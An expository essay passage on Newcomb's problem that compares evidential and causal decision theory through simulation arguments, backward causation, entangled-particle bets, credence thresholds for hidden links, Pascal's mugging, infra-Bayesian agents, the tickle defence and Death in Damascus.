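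If she is the real player, leaving the second box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. Let s be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose she cares about the real player's winnings in either case. The causal advantage of one-boxing is:

s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

One-boxing's advantage is positive when s is greater than 1,000/1,001,000, or about one in a thousand. Neal sets s at one half, which makes the advantage $499,500. Two-boxing no longer dominates, and a causal agent takes one box because her choice may cause it to be filled.

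This works even if the real player and the simulation don't count as one person. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice. Every version of the player chooses at random with the same probabilities. The best probability of one-boxing is about 99.98%, which earns eight cents more on average than always one-boxing. The prediction changes only if at least two simulations choose two boxes, and the real player sometimes gets the extra $1,000.

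CDT's recommendation depends on what the simulation cares about. The simulation never receives any money, and the predictor will presumably switch it off once it has chosen. If it is indifferent to the real player, the first term in the formula disappears and CDT recommends two-boxing again. But with s at one half, CDT recommends one-boxing if the simulation values each dollar the real player receives at more than a tenth of a cent. Neal doubts that complete indifference is coherent, since people care about future selves who differ slightly from their present ones. But the usual stipulation that players care only about their own winnings leaves open whether a simulation should count the real player's money as its own.

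The assumption about consciousness matters too. Someone certain that a simulation has no experiences can be certain that she isn't one, so s is zero. For her, the simulation is another way of making a forecast, and Neal would tell her to two-box. Someone unsure about consciousness could still one-box. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that simulations are conscious, and that if they are, she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real player, s is about 0.5%, five times the threshold. However, she should count only simulations whose answers determine whether a real box is filled. Neal sets aside the possibility of a simulation with no real player and no money.

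One could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the player doesn't know that the boxes were filled before she chose. Neal replies that this would make Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor impossible, which concedes part of Mackie's claim. If the scenario does count as Newcomb's problem, EDT and CDT agree about it, so the appeal of one-boxing with a nearly perfect predictor is not evidence for EDT.

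The weakest step in Neal's argument is the inference from high accuracy to simulation. His statistical method reaches 94% accuracy in a favourable population, and he doesn't prove an upper limit. He also accepts that many people favour one-boxing at 90% accuracy, so his explanation of the one-boxing intuition can't cover every case. The argument would apply more easily to an AI system running on a digital computer, because a predictor could copy the system exactly, but Neal leaves open whether such a system should make the same choice as a human.

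### Cheating and influence on the past

Cheating is a much simpler hidden cause. The opaque box might have a trapdoor that removes the million if you take both boxes. If your credence in this is just over one in a thousand, CDT recommends one-boxing.

Influence on the past is a stranger possibility. Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, imagines dwarfs, beings far smaller than atoms, in a universe with deterministic, classical physics. They track the particles in a player's body so precisely that they can predict her behaviour for the next 24 hours. They write either £1,000,000 or £0 on a cheque too small for any human instrument to detect, and the player then has one minute to take or leave an ordinary £1,000 cheque.

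The dwarfs are weak, and anything they do takes more than 24 hours to have an effect humans could notice, so they can't tell the player what they wrote before her time runs out. The delay also prevents the paradox of a player who learns the forecast and then defies it, because her supposed influence reaches back at most 24 hours and news of the forecast takes longer than that to reach her.

Schmidt accepts that one could describe all this without backward causation, since an earlier arrangement of particles led to both the forecast and the choice. But he argues that people who lived with the game would find it more natural to say that the choice influenced the forecast. In another version, robots kill a dwarf if they predict that the player will take the £1,000. Schmidt expects that a court would convict a player who knew this and took the money, even though the dwarf was already dead. If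 choices influence the past in this sense, the player gets the million by leaving the £1,000.

A causalist can accept every event in the story and still say that the forecast and the choice have a common cause. Neal finds no backward causation in the story, in the ordinary sense. His own assumptions may give another reason to one-box, because a computer that tracks every particle in the player's brain might be running her thoughts.

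Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, argue that such possibilities create a dilemma for causalists. They hold that causation rests on facts about rational choice, so the causalist can't simply declare that there is no causation and conclude that two-boxing is rational. But this is a difficulty only for people who accept that view. Others will say that the causal facts come first and that rational choice depends on them.

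### News from the future

Foreknowledge can create a correlation without any apparent causal route. Price uses such cases to test CDT in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2012), and Bourne and Caddick Bourne describe two of them in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (2024). In the first, God offers someone a bet on a fair coin, paying £100 for a correct bet on heads or £50 for one on tails. Satan, who can see the future, tells the bettor that the coin lands tails about 99% of the time when they bet. Based on the coin's chances alone, the expected payout is £50 for betting heads and £25 for betting tails. Given Satan's tip, it is about £1 for heads and £49.50 for tails, and Price thinks it would be perverse to ignore the tip.

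In the second case, an opaque box will contain £1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails tonight and nothing if it lands heads. A transparent box holds £1,000. Satan reports that the coin lands tails 99% of the time when people take only the opaque box, and heads 99% of the time when they take both. Price argues that anyone who followed the first tip should follow this one too and take only the opaque box.

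CDT can take the first tip into account because it makes tails more likely however the person bets. The second tip links the coin to the choice itself. A causalist who treats the coin's result as unaffected by her choice will still take both boxes.

But in Lewis's version of CDT, a dependency hypothesis can give odds instead of a definite result. "The coin has an even chance of landing tails, whatever I do" is then a single hypothesis. To value one-boxing under it, she needs her credence in tails given both the hypothesis and the act. Normally the known chance would set that credence at 50%, but Lewis made an exception for reliable news from the future. Under that exception, her credence is 99% and the formula recommends one-boxing. So CDT's advice depends on how finely she divides the dependency hypotheses. Price would avoid the conflict by defining causal dependence in terms of the evidence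 that a good evidential decision-maker would use.

Lewis himself was unsure about such cases. In a 1982 letter, he imagined someone who could greatly improve his odds of surviving a battle by spending all his money on armour. News from the future has revealed that he will survive, but not whether he will buy the armour. Lewis wrote that he had "no idea" whether buying it was rational, and he saw excellent reasons on both sides.

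Nikk Effingham thinks that time travel can bring CDT and EDT into agreement. In one of his examples, a treasure hunter reads in a newspaper from the future that a person with one thumb will find a valuable statue. Everyone at the dig has two thumbs, and there are shears nearby. Effingham holds that, under CDT, a hunter who wants the statue more than the thumb should cut the thumb off. Bourne and Caddick Bourne object that losing a thumb doesn't help anyone find a statue. It makes the hunter fit the report, but somebody else with one thumb could still be the finder. Their objection seems right unless the hunter also knows that nobody else will lose a thumb.

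Bourne and Caddick Bourne describe a predictor that receives a record from the future of how many boxes the player actually took. Here the choice helps to cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so a causal agent has an obvious reason to one-box. They suggest that she could still reasonably try to take both, because if an accident stopped her she would get the million without having deliberately given up £1,000. This reason is weak because, unless accidents are very common, trying to take both boxes will nearly always cause her to get only £1,000.

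### Bets on entangled particles

Physicists can produce a puzzling correlation of this kind in the laboratory. They prepare two particles together (an entangled pair), separate them, and measure each using one of three settings. Each measurement gives one of two readings. In a standard version, the readings always match when the settings are the same, but match only 25% of the time when the settings differ.

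Suppose both particles carried the same fixed list of three answers, one for each setting. Since there are only two possible readings, at least two of the answers must be the same, so at least one of the three pairs of different settings would produce a match. If the lists had nothing to do with which settings the experimenter chose, the average rate of matches across those pairs would be at least one in three, not one in four. John Bell proved in 1964 that no theory of this general kind can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics.

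Suppose an agent chooses a pair of different settings and can pay 30 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the readings match. She would lose an average of 5 cents per bet, so she should decline. But suppose she believes in the fixed lists and explains the low rate of matches by an acausal correlation between the lists and her choice of settings. If she follows CDT, she ignores that correlation. Whatever her credences about the lists, they imply at least a one-in-three chance of a match for at least one pair of settings. So she picks that pair, pays the 30 cents and expects to gain at least 3 cents. If she follows EDT, she uses the observed frequency and declines.

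Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, Decision Theory, and Bell's Theorem*, draws an analogy between Newcomb's problem and quantum experiments of this kind. Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, examine eight hypotheses about what explains the correlations. For three of them, they construct realistic decisions in which CDT conflicts with both EDT and the experimental statistics. They argue that even a small credence in any of the three is a strong reason to reject CDT. They find no conflict on the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible result occurs in some branch of reality.

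Whether CDT recommends the losing bet depends on what causes the correlation, which is disputed. Some physicists and philosophers have invoked backward causation to explain entanglement (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Backward Causation*). If the choice of settings influences the particles' earlier state, CDT takes that influence into account and can recommend declining the bet.

In *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper deny that these experiments are Newcomb problems. They argue that a causalist should take account of every lawlike correlation, including acausal ones. That would avoid the losing bet, but CDT would no longer ignore correlations the act does not cause. The causalist would then have to explain why a reliable predictor's forecasts don't count as lawlike too.

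In 2021, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raised a different objection to a version of the argument in Ahmed's own book. Schwarz points out that Ahmed's assumptions about the chances are exactly the ones Bell refuted. Ahmed had acknowledged that one can keep them only by denying that chances match long-run frequencies. If a causal agent instead gives each pair of settings the 25% chance of a match that experiments support, the agent will decline the bet, just as an evidential agent does.

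## How probable must a hidden link be before it changes the choice?

A player may not know which mechanism links her choice to the contents of the opaque box, or whether any mechanism does. She can still work out how confident she must be in a link before it changes what she should do. In Newcomb's problem, the required confidence is surprisingly low because the large prize is a thousand times the small one.

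### How accurate must a predictor be?

An evidential agent compares two sums:

One-boxing: P(full | one box) × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: P(full | both boxes) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Subtracting the second from the first shows that EDT recommends one-boxing when

P(full | one box) − P(full | both boxes) > 0.001

The 0.001 is the small prize divided by the large one. If the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice a person makes, the two conditional probabilities are p and 1 − p. The condition becomes 2p − 1 > 0.001, so p must exceed 0.5005. At 51% accuracy, the expected payoff is $510,000 for one-boxing and $491,000 for two-boxing. Neal points out that the argument from average returns, which its defenders usually make with a 90% or 95% accurate predictor, works just as well at 51%.

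Lewis's 1979 version doesn't require the predictor to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. He averaged the agent's credence that the process predicts correctly if she takes the thousand and her credence that it does so if she declines it. The evidential calculation favours one-boxing when this average exceeds (1 + the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger) / 2, which is again 0.5005. So a predictor could be right about 60% of one-boxers and only 41% of two-boxers, and EDT would still recommend one-boxing. The box would be full for 60% of one-boxers and 59% of two-boxers, and that one-point difference is worth $10,000.

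The threshold depends on how much the agent values the prizes. Lewis noted that the ratio of the small prize's value to the large one's may be somewhat higher than 0.001 for someone who values each extra dollar less than the last. If the large prize is worth only ten times as much as the small one, the prediction's accuracy must exceed 55%.

Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Under EDT, however, taking one box has an expected value almost $200,000 higher, and Neal suspects that many people would take one box. A player may doubt that a modest accuracy figure applies to her, because if the predictor is right 90% of the time, she may suspect that she belongs to an unusual tenth of the population for whom its forecasts are useless. That suspicion is much harder to hold when the predictor is right 99.99% of the time, since she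 would have to belong to an exceptional 0.01%.

### What if there may be no predictor?

Now suppose the player has credence q that a predictor of accuracy p filled the box. Otherwise, she thinks, its contents have nothing to do with her choice, and the box is full with some probability f. Then:

P(full | one box) = q × p + (1 − q) × f

P(full | both boxes) = q × (1 − p) + (1 − q) × f

The terms containing f cancel, so she doesn't need to know how likely the box is to be full without a predictor. EDT recommends one-boxing when

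q × (2p − 1) > 0.001

| Accuracy if the predictor exists | Credence needed for one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 100% | above 0.1% |
| 99% | above 0.102% |
| 90% | above 0.125% |
| 60% | above 0.5% |
| 51% | above 5% |

An evidential agent who is 99% sure that the story is a hoax should therefore still leave the second box behind, if she thinks the predictor would be 90% accurate if it existed.

This calculation assumes that her choice is not evidence about whether the predictor exists, which may be false. Suppose predictors mostly visit people who have studied decision theory, and such people mostly take both boxes. Two-boxing is then evidence that she is the kind of person predictors visit. Say the probability that a 90% accurate predictor exists is 0.1% given one-boxing and 0.2% given two-boxing, and that without a predictor the box is always empty. The box is full with probability 0.0009 if she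 takes one box and 0.0002 if she takes both. The difference is 0.0007, so she should take both. If she had used a single credence of 0.15% for both acts, the difference would have been 0.0012 and she would have taken one. The probability f that the box is full without a predictor also matters here, because it no longer cancels.

### Credence in a causal channel

A causal agent gives no weight to a link that is purely a correlation, however probable she thinks the link is. Lewis wrote that he would take the thousand however reliable the predictive process was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel held that the case for two-boxing holds even if the prediction is certain to be correct.

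The case is different if her choice might causally affect the contents. Let r be her credence that one-boxing would cause the box to be full and two-boxing would cause it to be empty. Let f be her credence that the box is full, given that her choice has no effect on it.

One-boxing: r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × f × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: (1 − r) × f × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is better when r exceeds 0.001, which is practically the same threshold as for a player who suspects that she is the predictor's simulation. The threshold is higher when the link is weaker. A trapdoor, for example, can remove a million from the box but cannot add one. If the player thinks there was only an even chance that the box held a million, one-boxing is better only when her credence in the trapdoor exceeds 0.002.

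So CDT recommends two-boxing only to someone at least 99.9% sure that her choice doesn't control the contents. Few people who watched a stranger make hundreds of correct forecasts would be that sure, since fraud is a more familiar explanation than superb prediction. Suppose a player gives 50% credence (q) to an honest predictor with 90% accuracy (p), 2% (r) to a causal channel, and 48% to no link. One-boxing then has the higher expected value under both theories, by $419,000 under EDT, which counts both kinds of link, and by $19,000 under CDT, which counts only the causal channel. The theories give different advice only if r is below 0.001 while r + q × (2p − 1) is above it.

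This agreement depends on the size of the prizes. If the most the opaque box could hold were $10,000, the causal threshold would rise to 10%, and the same player's 2% suspicion of a channel would be too small to change a causal agent's choice. Under EDT, she should still take one box.

It can also be unclear what r measures. Price and Liu discuss an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. For months, a man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to go on saying it. Price and Liu add a cost of two pence for each "Click!", which turns the case into a Newcomb problem. If every envelope would otherwise hold a bill for £1, then worth 240 pence, a causal agent should pay once her credence that the word prevents bills exceeds 1 in 120.

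But Dummett called this relation "quasi-causation" in 1954 and was writing of backward causation by 1964, with essentially the same kind of regularity in mind. More envelopes could make the man surer of the correlation without showing which description is right. A trapdoor is different because the player could open the box and look for one. The threshold for r is useful for hidden mechanisms like the trapdoor, but much less useful when the dispute is about the meaning of "cause".

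*The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom 2001) describes a player who doesn't know whether the predictor fills the box before she chooses or waits to see what she takes. Each happens about half the time, so r is about one half and CDT clearly favours one-boxing. Then a second, very reliable forecaster tells her that either she will take both boxes and the predictor will move afterwards, or she will take one box and the predictor has already moved. This makes r equal to her credence that she will take both. If she expects to take both, she should think her choice controls the contents, and so take one. If she is more than 99.9% sure she will take one, she should think the contents are fixed, and so take both. Either conclusion undermines the expectation that led to it. An evidential agent avoids this problem and takes one box.

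### Which way does the link point?

A player who suspects a hidden predictor should also ask what the predictor rewards. Some other being might fill the box only when it expects her to take both. If she has credence q′ in this perverse predictor, and it is as accurate as the ordinary one, EDT recommends one-boxing when

(q − q′) × (2p − 1) > 0.001

If the two predictors are equally accurate and offer the same prize, only the difference between the player's credences in them matters. With both predictors 90% accurate, a player who gives 1% to the ordinary predictor and 0.8% to the perverse one should take one box. If she gives 0.9% to the perverse one, she should take both. When the credences are equal, the links cancel and she should take both boxes for the certain $1,000, however probable it is that one of the links exists. If the predictors differ in accuracy or prize, she has to weight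 each credence by both before subtracting. She should count possible causal links in the same way, such as a hidden assistant who might add money when she reaches for the second box.

Treating the two credences as equal seems fair if she has made both predictors up. Someone who finds two boxes with no explanation can imagine a being that rewards restraint as easily as one that rewards greed, and she has no reason to think either more likely. But a little information would break the tie, such as an announced rule or a record of past rounds. The fame of Newcomb's problem might also break it, because anyone who sets out boxes like these has probably read about the problem and is more likely to copy the usual rule than to reverse it.

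The claim that q and q′ are equal is also stronger than it sounds. If the opaque box might hold $1 billion, the threshold falls to one in a million. At 90% accuracy, the two possibilities would then cancel only if q and q′ were within about 1.25 millionths of each other. A player who says she has no idea which way the link points can rarely justify such a precise claim. She might be able to say only that each credence is between 0.1% and 1%, so the difference could be anywhere from −0.9 to +0.9 percentage points. Setting it to zero because zero is in the middle gives her a precise opinion that she doesn't hold. The same problem arises on a larger scale in a vast universe that may contain both good and evil twins of the agent.

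### Would tiny credences take over every decision?

If a credence of about 0.1% is enough for a million-dollar prize, a smaller credence is enough for a larger one. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount, and has one-in-a-trillion credence in a 90% accurate predictor, should give up a guaranteed $1,000 if the possible prize exceeds $1.25 quadrillion. Anybody could seemingly control her choices by describing a large enough prize.

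This is a form of Pascal's mugging. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues a dialogue that Bostrom published in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to bring back more the next day. When Pascal says the chance of this is one in 1,000, the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's value. Whatever odds Pascal gives, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to outweigh them. A causal agent with a tiny credence in a causal channel faces the same problem, but more kinds of link count under EDT, so the mugger can appeal to more of them.

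Pascal could reply that the bigger the promise, the less he believes it. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, he puts the probability of receiving x promised days of bliss at 1 / (1,000,000 × (x + 1,000)), so no single promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger answers that for every promise of x days, 2^x colleagues are silently promising the same. Once Pascal includes them, the expected total grows without limit, even if he divides it by a huge number to reflect his disbelief. He can escape by making his probabilities fall exponentially, but the mugger asks what reason he has for this other than wanting to keep his wallet.

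A predictor who promises cash is less believable when the prize is larger, because very few people could hand over $1 million and nobody could hand over $1.25 quadrillion. Richard Jeffrey dismissed another gamble with unlimited prizes, arguing that anyone who offers it is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank. Hiller and Hasan think this objection doesn't rule out the mugger's offer, since he shows no funds and needs only some chance of keeping his word.

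Their own solution is that there are many muggers. Pascal notices the reward for handing over his wallet because somebody has described it. There may be just as many enormous rewards that nobody has mentioned for keeping it. If the two sets of rewards are symmetrical, he can disregard the one he was told about. In the notation above, the claim is that q and q′ are equal.

Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, considers the same move for infinite rewards and replies that it would be "suspiciously convenient" if exact symmetries cancelled in every case. An agent who gives full weight to tiny probabilities would then have to spend her time looking for slight asymmetries to exploit. This objection seems right against anyone who hopes that symmetry will remove the problem altogether. Hiller and Hasan's proposal is more plausible when the agent has no evidence for a link beyond having thought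 of it.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion, which is called fanaticism. On this view, any probability of a good outcome, however small, can outweigh a certain but modest benefit if the outcome is good enough. *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* introduces the idea with Dyson's Wager. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that are certain to prevent one death from malaria. She can instead fund speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter expected to be everywhere in the far future, for a tiny chance of an astronomically large benefit. Fanaticism favours the research if the possible benefit is large enough.

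An agent can also cap the value she assigns to any outcome. If nothing could be worth more than a million times as much as the $1,000, a link doesn't change an evidential agent's choice unless q × (2p − 1) exceeds one in a million. But near the cap, she becomes almost indifferent to further improvements, even enormous ones.

This casts little doubt on the thresholds for the ordinary prizes. People routinely take precautions against one-in-a-thousand risks without being considered fanatical. The worry becomes serious when the stakes are so large that the decision depends on credences nobody knows how to estimate.

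### Choosing without a credence

An agent who can't give q a value might choose by the worst case. She lists the hypotheses she can't rule out, finds the expected payoff of each act under each hypothesis, and picks the act whose lowest payoff is highest. The rule is called maximin. It needs no credences across the hypotheses, but it is very sensitive to which ones she lists:

| Hypothesis | Take one box | Take both boxes |
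|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictor, 90% accurate | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Perverse predictor, 90% accurate | $100,000 | $901,000 |
| No link, even chance of a full box | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| No link, empty box | $0 | $1,000 |

If she lists the ordinary predictor and an even chance that the box is full regardless of her choice, the lowest expected payoff is $500,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so she takes one box. If she replaces the even chance with the perverse predictor, the lowest expected payoff is $100,000 for one-boxing and still $101,000 for two-boxing, so she takes both. She also takes both if she adds to either list the possibility that the box is empty whatever she does, however unlikely she thinks that is.

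She may do better by randomising. Suppose she considers only two hypotheses, the ordinary predictor and the perverse one, and both predictors respond to the probability with which she one-boxes. Tossing a fair coin to decide then gives her an expected $500,500 under either hypothesis, about 500 times what she can guarantee without randomising.

Infra-Bayesianism develops worst-case choice into a theory of learning. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind for simple one-step decisions. The agent averages over possibilities as a Bayesian would when it has reasonable probabilities for them. When it has none, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, it keeps the possibilities as an unweighted set and judges each policy by the possibility in which that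 policy does worst.

Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a scale factor λ and an offset b. It gives a reward function f the value

λ × (the expected value of f under μ) + b

When an observation rules out some histories, the agent moves their value into the offset b, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating would discard it. This is meant to keep the agent's later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. If the set has only one member, the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian learning, and in four test environments the two agents behaved identically.

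The researchers tested the agent on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. The agent chose a probability of one-boxing, and a predictor of known accuracy read that probability and made its forecast. The agent always one-boxed when the accuracy was above 55% and always two-boxed when it was below, which maximised its average winnings. EDT gives the same threshold when one prize is ten times the other.

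We can learn little from this result about choosing under an uncertain link. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the predictor's accuracy and the full payoff table, so it had nothing to learn and no rival hypotheses to be cautious about. In their program, the agent settles on its policy before the predictor reads it, so the policy influences the forecast. A causal agent choosing among policies before the forecast would therefore also one-box with an accurate predictor. Yet Aryal and colleagues present the test as a success over classical decision theories, because CDT would two-box and EDT would one-box without modelling the causal structure.

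Another of their experiments gives a better idea of what caution costs. The agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a gambling machine, one of which pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better arm also has some chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that do, and measured regret, the expected reward lost relative to the best policy for someone who knew the world. These are the results for the Bayesian agent that always takes the arm it currently rates highest:

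| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Worst-case choice protected the agent when its credence was badly wrong, but when nearly every world was safe, the agent's median regret was about a hundred times that of a Bayesian agent with the right credence. With a possible hidden link, an agent faces a similar tradeoff. If a player chooses by worst case and lists an empty box among her hypotheses, she will give up the million whenever an ordinary predictor is real.

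## Does the correlation survive once the agent deliberates?

The thresholds for acting on a hidden link use the probabilities an agent has when she starts to deliberate, but deliberating can change them. As she works out what she wants and which way she is leaning, she learns things about herself, and from these she may be able to infer everything she could have inferred from her act. If so, a correlation that was strong at the start is gone by the time she chooses.

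### The smoking lesion

*Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005) uses the smoking lesion, a case much like the earlier one of a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. Susan knows that a hidden condition explains the whole correlation between smoking and cancer, and she would rather smoke whether or not she is going to get cancer. CDT therefore recommends smoking. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because smoking would be evidence that she has the condition. Lewis complained that such reasoning amounts to "managing the news". Sjölander uses the case as a running example because it divides people much less than Newcomb's problem does.

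Evidentialists can reply that Susan would not get any news from smoking. Presumably the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and Susan can notice whether she wants to. Suppose 200 people in every 1,000 have the lesion. Of those with the lesion, 90% want to smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. Of those who want to smoke, 80% do, and of those who don't want to, 10% do. Whether or not they smoke, 50% of people with the lesion and 5% of people without it get cancer.

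On these figures there are 338 smokers, and 146 of them (43%) have the lesion. Of the 662 non-smokers, only 54 (8%) have it. But among the 340 people who feel the desire, the share with the lesion is 53% for smokers and non-smokers alike. The risks of cancer are:

| What Susan knows about herself | Risk if she smokes | Risk if she abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% | 8.7% |
| She feels the desire | 28.8% | 28.8% |
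| She doesn't feel the desire | 6.4% | 6.4% |

In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, smoking adds 1 to an agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10, so EDT recommends abstaining only if smoking raises the probability of cancer by more than ten percentage points. In the first row of the table, smoking raises it by 15.7 points, so EDT recommends abstaining. In the other rows, the probability is the same whether or not the agent smokes, so EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does. Noticing the desire to smoke raises Susan's probability of cancer, but once she has noticed it, abstaining doesn't lower that probability.

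This reply is called the tickle defence, after the noticeable "tickle" that the lesion is supposed to produce. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed it in the early 1980s. In statistical terms, the desire screens off the act from the lesion, meaning that once Susan knows about the desire, she learns nothing more about the lesion from the act.

### What an agent may not notice

People don't always know their own motives. Suppose Susan is only 80% sure that what she feels is the desire in question, and that her feelings are evidence about the lesion only because they are evidence about the desire. Smoking should make her more confident that she has the desire, so her estimated risk of cancer is 28.1% if she smokes and 16.9% if she abstains. The gap is still more than ten points, so EDT recommends abstaining. If she were 90% sure, the gap would be about seven points and EDT would recommend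 smoking. The defence can therefore work even if she is somewhat unsure of her motives, but how unsure she can be depends on the stakes.

A more serious difficulty is that the lesion might affect how Susan reasons as well as what she wants, in which case nothing she can feel beforehand would reflect its whole influence. Suppose that among people who feel the desire, 90% of those with the lesion smoke, but only 60% of those without it do. Even if Susan were certain of her desire, she would then face a 33.3% risk if she smokes and 14.9% if she abstains, so EDT would again recommend abstaining.

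Eells answered that a common cause can influence a rational person's choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best, as Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. If she knows those beliefs and desires, she learns nothing more about the common cause from her act. Eells called such knowledge a metatickle. The argument holds whatever the lesion does in the brain, so long as it works through her beliefs and desires.

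Lewis accepted that this rules out Newcomb problems for a fully rational agent, if being fully rational includes knowing oneself. But he thought decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational. Their choices may have causes besides their beliefs and desires, or they may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are. Huttegger replies that CDT is also demanding, since people must weigh all the relevant causal relationships, and that the fair comparison is between the best versions of the two theories. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare ideals, but it helps Susan less if she can't tell why she is reaching for a cigarette.

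The defence is hardest to apply to Newcomb's problem. A predictor might forecast the player's final choice from something she can't detect, such as which consideration will occur to her last, so she would have no tickle to notice before she chooses. The stakes also make the defence much harder to sustain. Susan should smoke unless the gap in probabilities exceeds ten percentage points, but in Newcomb's problem EDT recommends one-boxing if the gap exceeds a tenth of a point. EDT would therefore still recommend one-boxing if the predictor were right only 50.1% of the time about people with exactly the player's thoughts and feelings.

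Evidentialists don't need the defence to justify one-boxing, since they can simply say that one-boxing is rational. Huttegger lists Ahmed both among the philosophers who lean towards EDT and among the critics who dispute the defence's basic assumptions.

### Can thinking it over lead an evidentialist to two-box?

Jeffrey's version of the defence, which doesn't mention a common cause, starts from the fact that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, not those she had at the start. By then she is almost certain what she will do, so doing it gives her hardly any further evidence. If the act no longer gives a Newcomb player any evidence about what is in the opaque box, EDT recommends taking both boxes.

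In 1982, the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that deliberation may never get that far. In his model, the agent has a credence about which act she will choose, and she shifts it towards whichever act currently looks better. Following Eells and Jeffrey, he assumed that the correlation between the act and the million fades as she becomes certain what she will do.

Suppose the gap between the two conditional probabilities of a full box is 3.2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the player's credence that she will take both. When she is undecided, the gap is 0.8 and one-boxing looks far better, so p falls. The gap then narrows until, when p is about 0.0003, it reaches 0.001 and the two acts look equally good. If she became any surer of one-boxing, two-boxing would look better and p would rise again. She therefore stays about 99.97% sure that she will take one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those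 nagging Eellsian doubts". She ends up certain of two-boxing only if she starts out more than 99.97% sure of it.

Eells responded by adding an urgency to act, which makes the agent avoid staying undecided. Huttegger objects that a wish to hurry is not part of EDT, so Eells in effect proposed a new decision theory.

Huttegger instead changes how the correlation fades. In Skyrms's version, it fades only as the agent becomes surer of her choice, so she stops learning about herself once the acts look equally good. In Huttegger's, she keeps examining her attitudes, and the two conditional probabilities keep moving closer together however sure she is. She may lean towards one-boxing at first, but as the gap closes, two-boxing eventually looks better, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes. Huttegger also argues that Skyrms's resting point is fragile, because weakening the correlation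 even slightly more would tip the agent towards two-boxing.

This shows that an evidentialist's deliberation need not stall before she reaches two-boxing. But the result depends mostly on the assumption that self-examination removes the correlation. Huttegger accepts that it may not. An agent may go over the same considerations without learning anything, or believe that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can find out by thinking. If enough of the correlation remains, she may end up one-boxing.

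Huttegger describes such an agent as lacking integrity, meaning that she doesn't regard her choice as based purely on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts. So EDT and CDT still disagree, but only when an agent thinks something besides her reasons is influencing her choice. This limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because anyone should suspect such an influence after watching a stranger predict hundreds of people who were all sure they were choosing freely.

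### When leaning towards an act counts against it

In Newcomb's problem a causal agent can ignore her own inclinations, because two-boxing pays more whatever was predicted, but in other cases her inclinations matter a great deal. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) discusses a story that Gibbard and Harper introduced into decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." Terrified, the man rides to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, because Death's appointment book had listed Aleppo all along.

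Now suppose the man knows that Death wrote the entry weeks ago, using a forecast that is 90% reliable whichever city the man chooses. Let survival be worth 100 and death 0, and let the ride cost 10:

| | The book names Damascus | The book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Ride to Aleppo | 90 | −10 |

If he expects to stay in Damascus, he should think that the book probably names Damascus, and CDT recommends riding to Aleppo. If he then expects to ride, he should think it probably names Aleppo, and CDT recommends staying. EDT consistently recommends staying, which has an expected value of 10, over riding, which has an expected value of 0. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that CDT's dependency hypotheses leave something out, and proposes functional decision theory instead.

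Egan uses a similar case to argue that CDT is wrong. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press it, and he would far rather live with psychopaths than die. Egan ranks the outcomes without putting numbers on them, but these fit his description:

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
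|---|---|---|
| Press | −100 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

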